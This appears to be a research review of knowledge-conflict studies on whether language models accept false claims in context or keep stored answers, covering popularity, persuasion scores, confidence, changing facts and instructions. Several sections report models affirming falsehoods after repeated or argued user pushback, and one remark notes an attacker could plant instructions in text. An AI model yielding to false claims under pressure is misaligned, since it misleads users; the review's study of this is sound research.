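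Ministral-3 14B counts as a failure for a different reason. It kept the true capital 62.6% of the time for the rarest tenth of countries and between 80% and 99% for every other group. The rank correlation doesn't capture this pattern because the change is all between the rarest group and the rest. We would expect roughly this pattern from a model that has firmly stored all but the rarest capitals.

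Capitals are also an easy subject, because even an obscure country appears in far more documents than an obscure novel does. A model that treats all capitals alike may still accept false claims about rarer subjects, but the evidence on them is thin. When Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence before questions from PopQA, four of the five recent models followed it at least 94% of the time even on the most viewed third of subjects, which left almost no resistance for popularity to predict. Only Llama 4 Maverick showed a clear trend, following the false sentence on 94.7% of the least viewed subjects and 72.0% of the most viewed.

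### Is a famous false answer more convincing?

Longpre and colleagues varied the popularity of the false answer in 2021 and found the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found for cities. They took questions whose answer was a person, sorted all the people in Wikidata into five equal groups by monthly page views, and made five versions of each passage, replacing the answer with a name from a different group each time. On questions that the model had trained on, or whose answers had appeared in training, it gave popular substitutes more often than obscure ones. When the substitute was obscure, the model more often gave the original answer or some other answer. Popularity made less difference on questions with unfamiliar answers.

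The original paper by Yu and colleagues leaves no doubt about the disagreement. They list the effect of the false city among their main findings, and they saw it in both model families, especially in the larger models. But the two experiments have little in common:

| | Longpre and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | T5, fine-tuned to answer from passages | Pythia and GPT-2, not fine-tuned |
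| Contrary text | Name swap in a full passage | One false sentence |
| False answer | A person from Wikidata | Another country's capital |
| Measure | Page views, compared with the original answer's | Mentions in the training text |
| More popular false answer | Accepted more often | Accepted less often |

The most important difference may be that the false capitals are capitals of other countries. If a model has often read that Beijing is the capital of China, that knowledge could make it less likely to accept Beijing as the capital of Poland. The effect should be much weaker for Palikir, which the model has seen named as a capital far less often. John Wayne, one of the substitutes that Longpre and colleagues used for Saint Peter at the gates of heaven, has no similar role that would conflict with the false claim. If this explanation is right, models should accept a famous city that is not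 a capital, such as New York, more readily than Beijing, but neither team tested this.

Longpre and colleagues' measure of popularity also makes their result harder to interpret. They plotted the model's answers against the difference in page views between the substitute and the original. The largest differences in the substitute's favour can only come from questions whose original answer is obscure. Part of the apparent effect of a popular substitute could therefore come from the model knowing the original answer less well. Strict matching may add to the effect, since a model that misspells an obscure substitute is not counted as having followed the passage.

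We can learn little about current chatbots from either result. Fouilhé and colleagues calculated frequencies for the false capitals but reported results only for the countries asked about, and Jeripity Venkata lists the false answer's popularity among the factors his analysis did not control for.

### Movement and acceptance

Counting answers shows only whether a text changed the reply. It misses a text that moved the model most of the way, and it doesn't distinguish a model that barely switched from one that switched completely. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores based on the model's probabilities. The persuasion score of a text c for a question q is

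persuasion(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) · ln [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers a. The formula is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and its unit is the nat. It compares the answer probabilities after the text with the baseline probabilities p(a | q). A score of zero means that the text changed nothing.

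Suppose a question has two possible answers, the stored one and the contrary one. At the start the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and after reading a text, 0.2 and 0.8. The score is

0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) = −0.30 + 1.66 = 1.36 nats.

Now take a model that starts undecided, at 0.5 and 0.5, and ends at 0.05 and 0.95:

0.05 ln(0.05/0.5) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.5) = −0.12 + 0.61 = 0.49 nats.

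The undecided model ends up assigning the contrary answer a higher probability, but its score is about a third as high because its probabilities changed less. The score also doesn't depend on the direction of the change. A text that supported the stored answer and moved the undecided model to 0.95 and 0.05 would also score 0.49. The persuasion score therefore measures how much the probabilities change, and a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the model accepted the claim.

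The susceptibility score belongs to the question, and so to the entity that the question is about. It is the average persuasion score over all the texts in the experiment:

susceptibility(q) = Σ_c p(c) · persuasion(c, q).

Formally, the baseline p(a | q) is the model's average over those texts, so the susceptibility score is a mutual information: how much knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the answer. With two possible answers, the score can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

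Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues applied the scores to six Pythia models and 122 relations, such as a country's official language. For each relation they took 50 real entities, such as the singer Adele, and had GPT-4 invent 50 more, such as "Udo König". They asked open and yes-no questions after each of 600 short texts. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities had significantly lower susceptibility than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations on open questions and 61 on yes-no questions. The researchers think the remaining relations may include many real entities that the model barely knew. The smallest model showed no significant difference on any relation.

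They also counted how often each entity and its answer appeared within 50 words of each other in Pythia's training text. The count's rank correlation with susceptibility was in the expected direction but weak, at −0.23. Frequent pairs rarely had high susceptibility scores, but scores for rare pairs ranged from low to high, so rarity alone doesn't guarantee that text will sway a model.

Only six of the 600 texts mentioned any given entity. A susceptibility score for Adele therefore largely reflects how much sentences about other people shift the model's answer about her. On open questions, sentences that named the entity shifted the answer more for at least 95% of relations, so they affect the score more than their number suggests. Still, the score only loosely indicates how a model would respond to a direct contradiction.

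The model's actual answers confirm that how far a text moves the model is different from whether the model accepts the text's claim. On open questions, texts the model accepted had significantly higher persuasion scores than texts it didn't accept for 59% of relations. On yes-no questions, this was true for only 34%. An entity's memorization ratio was also only loosely related to its susceptibility.

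The same gap may help settle a disagreement about assertive wording. Adding "definitely" to a claim raised its persuasion score on most yes-no questions but few open ones. The researchers suspect that the word simply makes "Yes" a more likely next word. In 2026, Du, Kümpel and colleagues counted answers to paired yes-no questions and found no consistent advantage for expressions of certainty. Their test also required a model to deny the original fact, and an assertive word could easily raise the odds of "Yes" without causing that denial.

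### The model's own confidence

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) used the probability a model assigns to its own closed-book answer to predict whether it would keep that answer or adopt the one in a text it was given. The test covered more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, years, names and places. GPT-4o wrote the questions from real web pages, and the researchers then altered the answer in each page's text. The models tested are now more than two years old.

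Some models accepted text that contradicted their stored answers much more often than others. When the stored answer was right and the text was wrong, GPT-4o gave the text's answer 60.8% of the time and its own 32.7%, a memorization ratio of 0.35. Claude Opus gave the text's answer 31.3% of the time and its own 58.5%, a ratio of 0.65.

In all six subjects, the three models with available probabilities (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3) followed the text less often when they were more confident in their closed-book answer. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so a model that was 90% sure of its answer would follow the text 8 to 36 percentage points less often than one that was 10% sure. GPT-4 followed the text less, and its confidence mattered more, when the prompt allowed it to use reasonable judgement than when the prompt told it to stick strictly to the text.

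Confidence can help choose between the answer a model gives without the text and the one it gives with it. Wu and colleagues measured the model's confidence in both answers, ranked each score against those for other answers of the same kind, and kept the answer that ranked higher. On questions where at least one source was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, although it also made the model reject correct text more often.

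But models can be confident in wrong answers. Llama 3 gave its closed-book answers about names an average probability of 77%, but only 16.5% of them were correct. Confidence is therefore a limited measure of knowledge, though it may still predict resistance, since a model could be as unlikely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found no such relationship in *DYNAMICQA*. They sampled ten closed-book answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and measured their spread, known as semantic entropy. In Llama 2 7B, semantic entropy had a correlation of only 0.003 with how far a text shifted the model's answers. As a predictor of whether a model adopted the text's answer, it had a tiny effect whose sign varied between models. Without context, their three models correctly answered only 7% to 13% of the questions about stable and changing facts, whereas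 GPT-4o correctly answered 47% of the questions by Wu and colleagues. If nearly every closed-book answer is a guess, differences in confidence may not separate the facts a model knows from those it doesn't. That would explain the conflicting results, but nobody has run both measures on the same questions.

### How far the claim is from the truth

The earlier name swaps replaced an answer with a random one, so some false claims were close to the truth and others absurd. Wu and colleagues controlled how far each false claim was from the truth. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. They gave names and places three replacements, so Bob Green became Rob Greene (a similar real name), Bilgorn Grevalle (an invented name) and Blob Lawnface (a joke).

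The models accepted a claim less often the further it was from the truth. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. Without a text, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted the text's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the text gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. It also accepted a text that moved a politician's appointment from 1976 to 1965, but ignored one that moved it to 1899. It did, however, accept a speed-skating record that was ten times too long.

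The researchers describe distance as measured from the model's own answer in one place and from the correct answer in another. The two answers differ whenever the model is wrong, which for GPT-4o was 53% of the time. Someone who doesn't know the correct answer can use only the distance from the model's answer as a predictor.

Implausible claims can also distort results about popularity. Jeripity Venkata read the 60 false sentences that Llama 4 Maverick had resisted and found that most contradicted facts the model knew, but a minority were obviously impossible. One made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another credited *Breaking Bad*, which first aired in 2008, to John Farrow, a film director who had died decades earlier. A model can reject such a claim without knowing the right answer if it knows roughly when the subject lived or the programme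 aired. Models are more likely to know these dates for famous subjects, so random false answers may make them look more resistant to false claims about popular facts than they would be if the false answers were plausible.

### Facts that change

A model may have read several answers to the same question because the answer changed or because people disagree about it. Marjanović and colleagues call such facts dynamic and expected models to respond differently when a text contradicts them. They used Wikidata edits as a stand-in for change and took 2,500 facts from PopQA that nobody had edited and 2,495 that editors had changed, up to 23 times. They added 694 disputed facts from controversial Wikipedia articles, where one editor had reversed another's change.

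For the stable and changing facts, each model read a real Wikipedia passage and a name swap that used a similar name. For the disputed ones, it read the two rival versions from the article's history. The table shows how often the model gave the passage's answer after giving a different one without it:

| Kind of fact | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never edited | 78.4% | 70.5% | 61.5% |
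| Edited | 61.0% | 51.6% | 44.8% |
| Disputed | 63.8% | 62.5% | 59.5% |

Models most readily accepted claims that contradicted facts that never change. The researchers concluded that retrieval will be least effective for the facts that most often need updating.

I think the results support a narrower conclusion. Llama 2 adopted the passage's answer 17 points less often on edited facts than on unedited ones, but it repeated its own earlier answer only 3 points more often (9.4% against 6.2%). In the other two models, the difference in repeated answers was below 2 points. Most of the shortfall therefore came from replies that matched neither the passage nor the earlier answer, which looks more like trouble reading the passage than persistence of a stored fact. A passage about something that has changed may well mention several past answers, and a name swap replaces only one of them. Half of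 these passages were also unaltered, and the models rarely answered correctly beforehand, so many of the successful "updates" supplied a fact that the model lacked.

The proposed explanation for the effect is also weakly supported. If training had left several competing answers in the weights, closed-book answers should vary more for edited facts than for unedited ones. They did in Mistral and Qwen2, but in Llama 2 they varied slightly less.

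### Page views against edit counts

Marjanović and colleagues then compared the predictors directly, using only the edited facts and only the cases in which the model either adopted the passage's answer or repeated its own. They fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each predictor with the others held constant. The table shows how many percentage points the passage's chance of winning fell when each predictor rose by one standard deviation:

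| Predictor | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to the fact | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Page views of the true answer | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Page views of the subject | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Edits are clearly the best predictor only in Llama 2. In the other two models, the true answer's page views predict about as well. In all three, the true answer's page views predict better than the subject's page views, the measure most studies use. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper about this work, calls change the strongest and most consistent predictor of resistance across models. Change is a consistent predictor, but the figures for Mistral don't show that it is the strongest.

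The number of edits looks like a better predictor if we measure how far the text shifted the model's answers. In Llama 2, that shift had a correlation of −0.27 with the number of edits and only 0.10 with the subject's page views. The positive correlation with page views means that the text tended to shift answers slightly more on popular subjects, although in the regression the passage won slightly less often on them. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the regression holds other predictors constant and leaves out many cases. Still, a popular fact might leave more room for the model's answers to shift and yet be harder to overturn, as in the worked example of the persuasion score.

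In 2026, Jeripity Venkata compared the two predictors again, using five newer models and 450 PopQA questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The test confronted each model with its earlier answer. The subject's page views strongly predicted resistance, but edits didn't predict it at all. The two measures had almost no correlation (−0.002). He suggests that frequency matters more for stable facts and change matters more for unstable ones.

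That reading is reasonable, but he did not test edit counts fairly. He counted every change to a subject's Wikidata entry, about 70 on average, whereas Marjanović and colleagues counted only changes to the fact in question. Rand Paul's entry can change often without anyone editing his father's name. A fair comparison would count edits to each fact and include both stable and changing facts. Jeripity Venkata lists this test as a priority.

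For now, the best predictor depends on the question. For stable facts about people and creative works, page views have better support, and the true answer's page views deserve more attention than they get. For facts that change, the number of edits adds predictive information beyond popularity, though part of that may be due to the difficulty of the passages. For doses, dates and other numbers, the claim's distance from the truth helps predict whether a model accepts it, as does the model's own confidence where its developer reveals it, but Wu and colleagues did not test either against page views. None of these predictors is strong. In the regressions by Marjanović and colleagues, edits, both kinds of page views and two measures of uncertainty together explained only 12% to 20% of the variation in whether models accepted the passage's claim or kept their own answer.

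## Earlier answers, instructions and multi-step reasoning

A fact's popularity barely predicted whether models accepted a contrary claim when Jeripity Venkata put the claim in a single sentence before the question. When he kept the sentence but changed the text around it, popularity began to matter. He concludes that studies of knowledge conflict have mixed up three situations. He expects the quality of the text to determine the answer when a model is given only a contrary text, and the fact's popularity to determine it when the model's own answer is also present. When the prompt states which source to use, he expects the model to follow that instruction.

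### After the model has answered

One of his questions asks for the director of an obscure film by Gus Trikonis, and the contrary sentence names David Nutter. He presented sentences like this in three ways:

- **Alone.** The prompt contains the sentence and the question.
- **Reminder.** A single message begins with "You said" and the model's closed-book answer, then gives the sentence and the question.
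- **Conversation.** The prompt contains an earlier exchange in which the user asks the question and the model gives its closed-book answer. The user then writes "New source disagrees", gives the sentence and asks again.

The table shows how often each model followed the contrary sentence, first for the least viewed third of the 450 PopQA subjects and then for the most viewed third:

| Model | Alone | Reminder | Conversation |
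|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% → 98.7% | 98.0% → 91.3% | 95.3% → 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% → 98.7% | 99.3% → 98.7% | 94.6% → 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% → 97.3% | 96.7% → 98.0% | 96.0% → 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% → 94.0% | 83.3% → 78.0% | 64.4% → 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% → 72.0% | 82.0% → 52.7% | 84.6% → 53.8% |

In the conversation, four models followed the sentence 21 to 31 percentage points less often on the most viewed subjects than on the least viewed, while Gemini's rate barely changed. DeepSeek looks like the most resistant model, but more than half of its replies that didn't follow the sentence gave neither answer.

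Jeripity Venkata measured the effect of popularity with a logistic regression. It works with the odds of acceptance, which are the chance that a model follows the sentence divided by the chance that it keeps its answer. For Claude in the conversation, the coefficient is −0.39 for each unit of the natural logarithm of page views. A tenfold increase in views is 2.30 such units, so it multiplies the odds by

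e^(−0.39 × 2.30) = 0.41.

The size of this effect in percentage points depends on the starting rate. If Claude follows the sentence 95.3% of the time (odds of about 20 to 1), a tenfold increase in views lowers the rate to 89% (about 8 to 1), and a hundredfold increase lowers it to 77% (3.4 to 1). If the starting rate is 50%, a tenfold increase lowers it to 29%.

The coefficients for the other models lie between −0.38 and −0.50. Gemini's is the largest but by far the least certain, and it is not statistically significant when replies that gave neither answer count as a separate outcome. A second regression, which covers all five models and includes edit counts, has a coefficient of −0.92 for popularity. That looks more than twice as strong, but the effect would be nearly the same if this regression used base-10 logarithms.

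### Stored knowledge or a guess

These results don't show that Claude gives up obscure facts it knows, because the analysis didn't separate right first answers in the conversation from wrong ones, and the models had presumably guessed more often on the obscure subjects.

Guessing could explain much of the difference between the popularity groups. If Claude never defended a wrong answer and defended 29% of its right ones regardless of popularity, it would produce almost exactly the reported rates by answering correctly on 16% of the least viewed third, 42% of the middle third and 98% of the most viewed third. These hypothetical accuracies average 52%, which is Claude's actual closed-book accuracy. However, Claude is unlikely to have reached 98% on a group that starts at about 2,900 views a month, so popularity probably has some effect of its own, though its size can't be determined from the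 published figures.

It's also unclear why the conversation had more effect than the reminder. Jeripity Venkata argues that commercial models treat "You said" as more user text, whereas an answer in the model's own turn creates a real conflict. But the wording changed too, although he writes that only the structure of the conversation did. "New source disagrees" signals a contradiction and attributes the claim to an unnamed source. Either could make a model more careful, although models can also give too much weight to criticism of their answers.

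Another possibility is that the model is being consistent with the transcript, regardless of what its weights contain. The model's earlier answer is now in the prompt, so it can copy that instead of the contrary name. This can't be the whole explanation, because the transcript contains the earlier answer for both obscure and famous subjects, yet four of the models defended it more often for famous ones. Replacing the earlier answer with one the model would never have given would help separate the two explanations.

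Jeripity Venkata's evidence for his framework is uneven. He says that coherence decides the answer when a text appears alone, but every contrary text in his experiment was one plain sentence, so he could not test the effect of varying coherence. He supports this claim by comparing the studies by Longpre and colleagues and Xie and colleagues, which has all the difficulties described earlier.

He also makes two mistakes. His discussion of safety says GPT-5.5 followed the sentence in the conversation 94.6% of the time on well-known facts, but his table gives 94.6% for the least viewed third and 71.0% for the most viewed. One of the contradictions he sets out to resolve is between Xie and colleagues and a paper he attributes to Augenstein and colleagues. The preprint number he lists for the second paper belongs to the first, so the supposed disagreement appears to be between two experiments by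 the same team.

### Telling the model which source to use

Instructions had a larger effect than popularity. Jeripity Venkata took 100 of the questions and asked the models each one under two instructions, with the same contrary sentence in both cases. The first instruction was to answer "based ONLY on the following document" and to use no prior knowledge. The second was to answer from the model's own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors.

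With the first instruction, every model followed the contrary sentence in 100% of the replies that gave either answer. With the second, the rate fell to 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude, 11.8% for Gemini, 50.6% for Llama and 70.8% for DeepSeek. The smallest drop, 29 points for DeepSeek, is about as large as the largest difference between obscure and famous subjects.

It would be natural to assume that Claude gave its stored answer the other 92.4% of the time, and he describes the result that way. But his rates for the three popularity groups imply fewer contrary answers than his overall rates do. The two sets of figures agree exactly if the overall rates leave out every reply that gave neither answer. From that we can work out how the 100 replies under the second instruction must have divided:

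| Model | Contrary answer | Stored answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 |

The instruction was very effective at stopping the three commercial models from repeating the false claim, but much less effective at restoring their earlier answers. Gemini gave its stored answer less than half the time. Some replies in the last column may be refusals or new guesses, and others may be stored answers that the search for names missed.

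Under the second instruction, popularity still made a difference for the two open models. DeepSeek followed the sentence on 76.5% of the least viewed subjects and 39.4% of the most viewed, and Llama on 55.9% and 27.3%. For the three commercial models, the difference is four questions in the least viewed group against none or one in the most viewed, which is too few to interpret.

The 100% rate is weak evidence that the models believed the sentence, because a person told to answer only from a document would also say "David Nutter", and would be right to. When the sentence appears alone, with no instruction, the model has to guess whether the user wants the document's answer or the true one, and a prompt that states a fact and then asks about it looks a lot like a reading exercise. The form of the question can have a similar effect. Fouilhé and colleagues found that a change of wording reversed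 Qwen3-14B's preference. Models may therefore accept a bare assertion almost every time partly because they assume the user wants the document's answer. Gemini's results fit this explanation well, since it followed the sentence in all three of the earlier set-ups but rarely when told to use its own knowledge.

Jeripity Venkata suggests that developers could instruct models to check claims from unverified sources against their own knowledge. He hasn't tested this instruction against an attacker, who could add other instructions to the planted text. The instruction would also make models less likely to accept true corrections.

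### Repeating a claim and arguing for it

When a model resists a false claim in a longer conversation, the user can either repeat the claim or give reasons for it. In *The Earth is Flat because*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared these two approaches on five models from that year, using only questions that each model had first answered correctly. One question asked which biblical character was swallowed by a whale, and the false answer was Noah instead of Jonah.

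Each conversation opened with the bare claim, followed by up to three more messages. In one version these just repeated the claim. In the others, GPT-4 wrote them as appeals to logic, to the speaker's credentials or to emotion. The logical appeal for the claim about Noah cited palaeontology to argue that the only whale able to swallow a man was extinct by Jonah's time. Because a model may agree with the user in its reply without changing its answer to the question, the researchers asked the question again in multiple-choice form after each message and left this exchange out of the conversation's history.

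The bare assertion changed between 4.1% and 63.4% of the answers. By the end of the conversation, the share had risen to 20.7% for GPT-4, 50.1% for ChatGPT and 78.2% for Llama 2 7B. Logical appeals misled the model more often than repetition, emotional appeals or appeals to credentials in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Appeals to credentials misled it most often in the other five.

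This is useful evidence about coherence because it holds the claim and the conversation constant. The content of an appeal seems to matter, not only its length. Logical appeals are much longer than a repeated sentence, which could explain their advantage over repetition, but emotional appeals are also full paragraphs, written by the same model for the same claim, and they never did best. The reasons don't have to be true, since GPT-4 invented them.

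The effect of repetition is less certain. Three more repetitions multiplied ChatGPT's rate of wrong answers by 1.4 to 1.7, depending on the question set, and GPT-4's by 1.4 to 2.0. In relative terms, GPT-4's rate rose as much as ChatGPT's. Xu and colleagues call GPT-4 "nearly immune to repetition", but the difference must be due to its much lower starting rate.

Some of the increase may also be due to chance. The researchers chose questions that GPT-4 could answer, but when they asked again with slightly more randomness in its output, it failed to answer 4.6% of them correctly before any attempt to persuade it. Each conversation stops at the first wrong answer, so every extra round is another opportunity for a random error, and the total number of wrong answers can never go down. Replacing the false claim with neutral messages would show how large this effect is.

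Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested much longer repetition in a 2026 *Scientific Reports* study. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", and sent each one to a model 50 times in a single conversation (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*). Across the 5,000 replies from each model, ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed the false statement 12.3% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 3.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.08%. The other four models did so less than 1.5% of the time.

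ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements on the first message and 18 on the fiftieth. It sometimes alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement. A test that stops at the first wrong answer, like the one by Xu and colleagues, would count such a case as a lasting change in its answer.

The researchers also measured how obscure each statement was by counting its Google results. Obscure statements made up 18% of the prompts and 23.4% of the affirmations, so models were about 1.4 times as likely to affirm an obscure statement as any other. This effect is much smaller than the one in Jeripity Venkata's conversations, and it may not apply to newer models, since ChatGPT 3.5 produced more than half of all the affirmations. The University of Arizona's news release, *Study*, reports that all seven models were more susceptible on obscure topics, but for Claude that can only be based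 on four replies out of 5,000.

A second experiment used 33 increasingly forceful messages, from mild disagreement to insults. The University of Arizona reports that DeepSeek-R1 was the most persuadable model here, but mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably. Insults also aren't arguments in the sense used by Xu and colleagues, so this experiment didn't test whether reasons work better than repetition.

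In the Arizona experiment, older models rejected a false claim nearly every time, even after it was repeated up to 50 times, while newer models in the Jeripity Venkata experiment accepted one after a single sentence. The choice of facts explains part of the difference, because far more people write about cheese than about the films of Gus Trikonis. The tasks also differed. In Arizona, the user's message was the false statement itself, so the obvious reply was to say whether it was true. In the other experiment, the user stated something and then asked a question that the statement answered. A model that is good at judging claims can still repeat a false one when it appears as background to a question.

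Even on famous subjects, though, chatbots may accept false claims when the user pushes. *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, from the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), describes a 2026 audit of five chatbots on the 1,000 top-rated films on IMDb and the 1,000 most downloaded novels. The researchers had each chatbot produce true and false statements about these works, check them, and then respond to a nudge from the user. Claude resisted best, while Gemini and DeepSeek accepted the falsehood nearly half the time. According to RIT, a follow-up nudge increased agreement by 28 percent. Many of the falsehoods concerned details within a work, such as a reference to Hitler in a film. A model may know a film well without having stored details of every scene, so a subject's popularity is a poor guide to whether the model knows a particular detail about it.

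### Tasks that need different knowledge

In the studies covered so far, the model nearly always had to name something. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen*, kept the facts the same and varied the task. In one task, the model had to copy a sentence from a passage. In others, it had to answer from the passage alone, answer from its own knowledge alone, or report both views and explain how they differed.

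The researchers also varied how plausible the contrary passage was. If a model believes that a boulder from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contrary passage might attribute them to the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one to a dance party. The researchers counted a view as a model's belief only if the model gave it under several wordings of the question. They tested Mistral, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5, three open models with about 7 billion parameters each.

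A contradiction made little difference when the models only had to copy a sentence. In every other task, they did best with a passage that agreed with their belief, worse with a plausible contradiction and worst with an implausible one. This was true even when the prompt told them to ignore their own beliefs and use only the passage. When the prompt told them to use only their own knowledge, contrary passages still caused errors. The pattern held when the researchers kept only the cases that a model got right every time with an agreeing passage.

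Sun and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the 100% rate that Jeripity Venkata found with the "only the document" instruction. His task was much easier, because the answer was a name in the document's only sentence. Sun and colleagues used smaller, older models, which often had to infer the answer from a longer passage. Their result suggests that an instruction may be enough for looking up a name but not for drawing a conclusion, which takes more steps at which stored knowledge could interfere. Whether this still happens in the strongest current models is an open question.

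The gap between plausible and implausible contradictions may partly reflect how the passages were made. The plausible passages came from existing collections of real disagreements, while GPT-4o produced the implausible ones by rewriting a passage that agreed with the model's belief. A rewritten passage may be harder to follow for reasons other than its absurd claim. The gap between agreeing and plausible passages avoids this problem because both types came from the original collections.

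Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) put less emphasis on plausibility in the final version of *Task Matters*. They conclude that the harm from a contradiction also depends on how much knowledge the task requires. When they added an explanation of the conflict or repeated the contrary information, the models relied more on the context. This helped when the task called for the passage's answer and hurt when it called for the model's own. Xu and colleagues also found that reasons and repetition increase acceptance.

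Researchers often have one model grade another's answers, and Sun and colleagues found that a conflict between the text and the grader's own knowledge distorts the grades. This could affect any study of knowledge conflict that uses a model to decide which answer a reply gave, although matching a name is simpler than grading a free-form explanation.

### Single facts and chains of reasoning

Xie and colleagues found that some models keep their stored answers more often on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps, than on PopQA. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, repeated the comparison with six newer models in ten languages. They translated 898 questions from PopQA and 1,000 from StrategyQA, gave each model one contrary passage per question, in the same language, and measured how often the model kept a correct stored answer.

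On average, the models kept their correct answers 13.4% of the time on PopQA and 28.4% of the time on StrategyQA, but the rates varied widely between models. In English, the larger of two Qwen3 models kept 17.8% of its correct answers on PopQA and 51.4% on StrategyQA, while Aya Expanse, an open multilingual model, kept 13.3% on PopQA and 11.8% on StrategyQA.

Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that knowledge within a chain of reasoning is harder to displace. That may be so, but the two sets of questions also differed in their contrary passages and answer formats. The passages for PopQA were based on Wikipedia, while a language model wrote those for StrategyQA. On StrategyQA's true-or-false questions, a model that doesn't give the contrary answer almost always has to give its stored one. On PopQA, it can give a third answer, which counts as giving up the stored one. This difference in format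 alone would make models look more resistant to contrary claims on StrategyQA.

Guessing complicates the comparison in the other direction. Closed-book accuracy on StrategyQA was between 47% and 74%, and random guessing would get about half of its yes/no questions right. Aya answered 62.8% correctly in English. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know, more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses, which should be easy to displace. Resistance on StrategyQA could therefore be higher than 28.4% for answers based on knowledge.

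The prompt also told the models to answer from the provided context, so many of the "persuaded" replies were just following that instruction. Zhao and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that support it, because they wanted the immediate response. The results are therefore little evidence of how a model behaves when it can work through a multi-step question and find that the passage can't be right.

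The models accepted corrections about as readily as falsehoods. When the stored answer was wrong and the passage was right, they adopted the right answer 81.0% of the time on PopQA. When the stored answer was right and the passage was wrong, they abandoned the right answer 86.6% of the time. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because a model can abandon its stored answer without adopting the passage's. Still, there is no sign that models were much less likely to abandon a stored answer on these questions when it was right.

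Differences between languages were small. On PopQA, the share of correct answers that models kept ranged from 10.7% in Afrikaans to 16.4% in Chinese. The amount of training text in a language looks like a weak predictor of resistance. Zhao and colleagues associate the two on StrategyQA because English and German are both above 30%, but Icelandic, with far less text, is at 30.5%, and Japanese, with a great deal, is at 26.0%. The Icelandic average depends heavily on one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

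### Reasoning from an altered document

A model can also use stored knowledge without stating it as the answer. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (*MemoReason*, 2026) tested whether familiarity affects how well a model reasons from a document. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions for each. Some questions ask for a fact in the text, while others require arithmetic, reasoning about dates or another kind of inference. They then made ten fictitious versions of each document by replacing its people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones.

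The replacements had to follow rules, so they were made much more carefully than the name swaps of 2021. If a document says an accident had fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must still add up. Dates must stay in order, and a place name must match the word for its inhabitants. Fifteen people checked the questions and rules, and changed almost half of the questions and answers Claude had drafted.

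All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents when the answer depended on the replaced details. On the reasoning questions, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 95.7% on the real documents to 92.3% on the fictitious ones.

These fictitious documents don't contradict anything the model has stored, because the people and places in them don't exist. The drop therefore measures the benefit of familiarity. A model that reads about the real Apollo programme can get the answer from memory as well as from the text, so it is more likely to answer correctly. Consistent with this, only three of the nine models did clearly worse on questions whose answers stay the same after the replacement.

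Replacing only some of the details in a document creates a conflict, because the document then makes false statements about real people and places. Tighidet and colleagues varied the proportion of replaced details and found that accuracy fell as the proportion rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as the document became entirely fictitious. This recovery suggests that familiar names next to false details cause additional errors, since accuracy should have kept falling if unfamiliarity were the only problem.

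Incoherence in the documents could also explain the result. The rules keep the numbers and dates consistent, but a document whose people are half real and half invented may still be incoherent, as a document is after a name swap. The real names may suggest one answer and the invented names another. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a conflict between the text and the model's weights from a conflict within the text.

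When models failed reasoning questions about fully fictitious documents, they gave the answer from the real document only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time, so they were not skipping the reasoning and reciting a memorized answer. But the test doesn't measure how often they would do so in a conflict, because a document in which every name is invented contains few cues to the original. The same count on the half-replaced documents would be more informative.

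More reasoning improved accuracy, but models still did better on familiar, real documents than on fictitious ones. The version of OLMo 3 that reasons step by step was 15.0 points more accurate than the plain version on reasoning questions about real documents and 12.6 points more accurate on those about fictitious ones, so the gap widened slightly. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort, had a gap of 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 at medium and high effort, though the increase could be due to chance.

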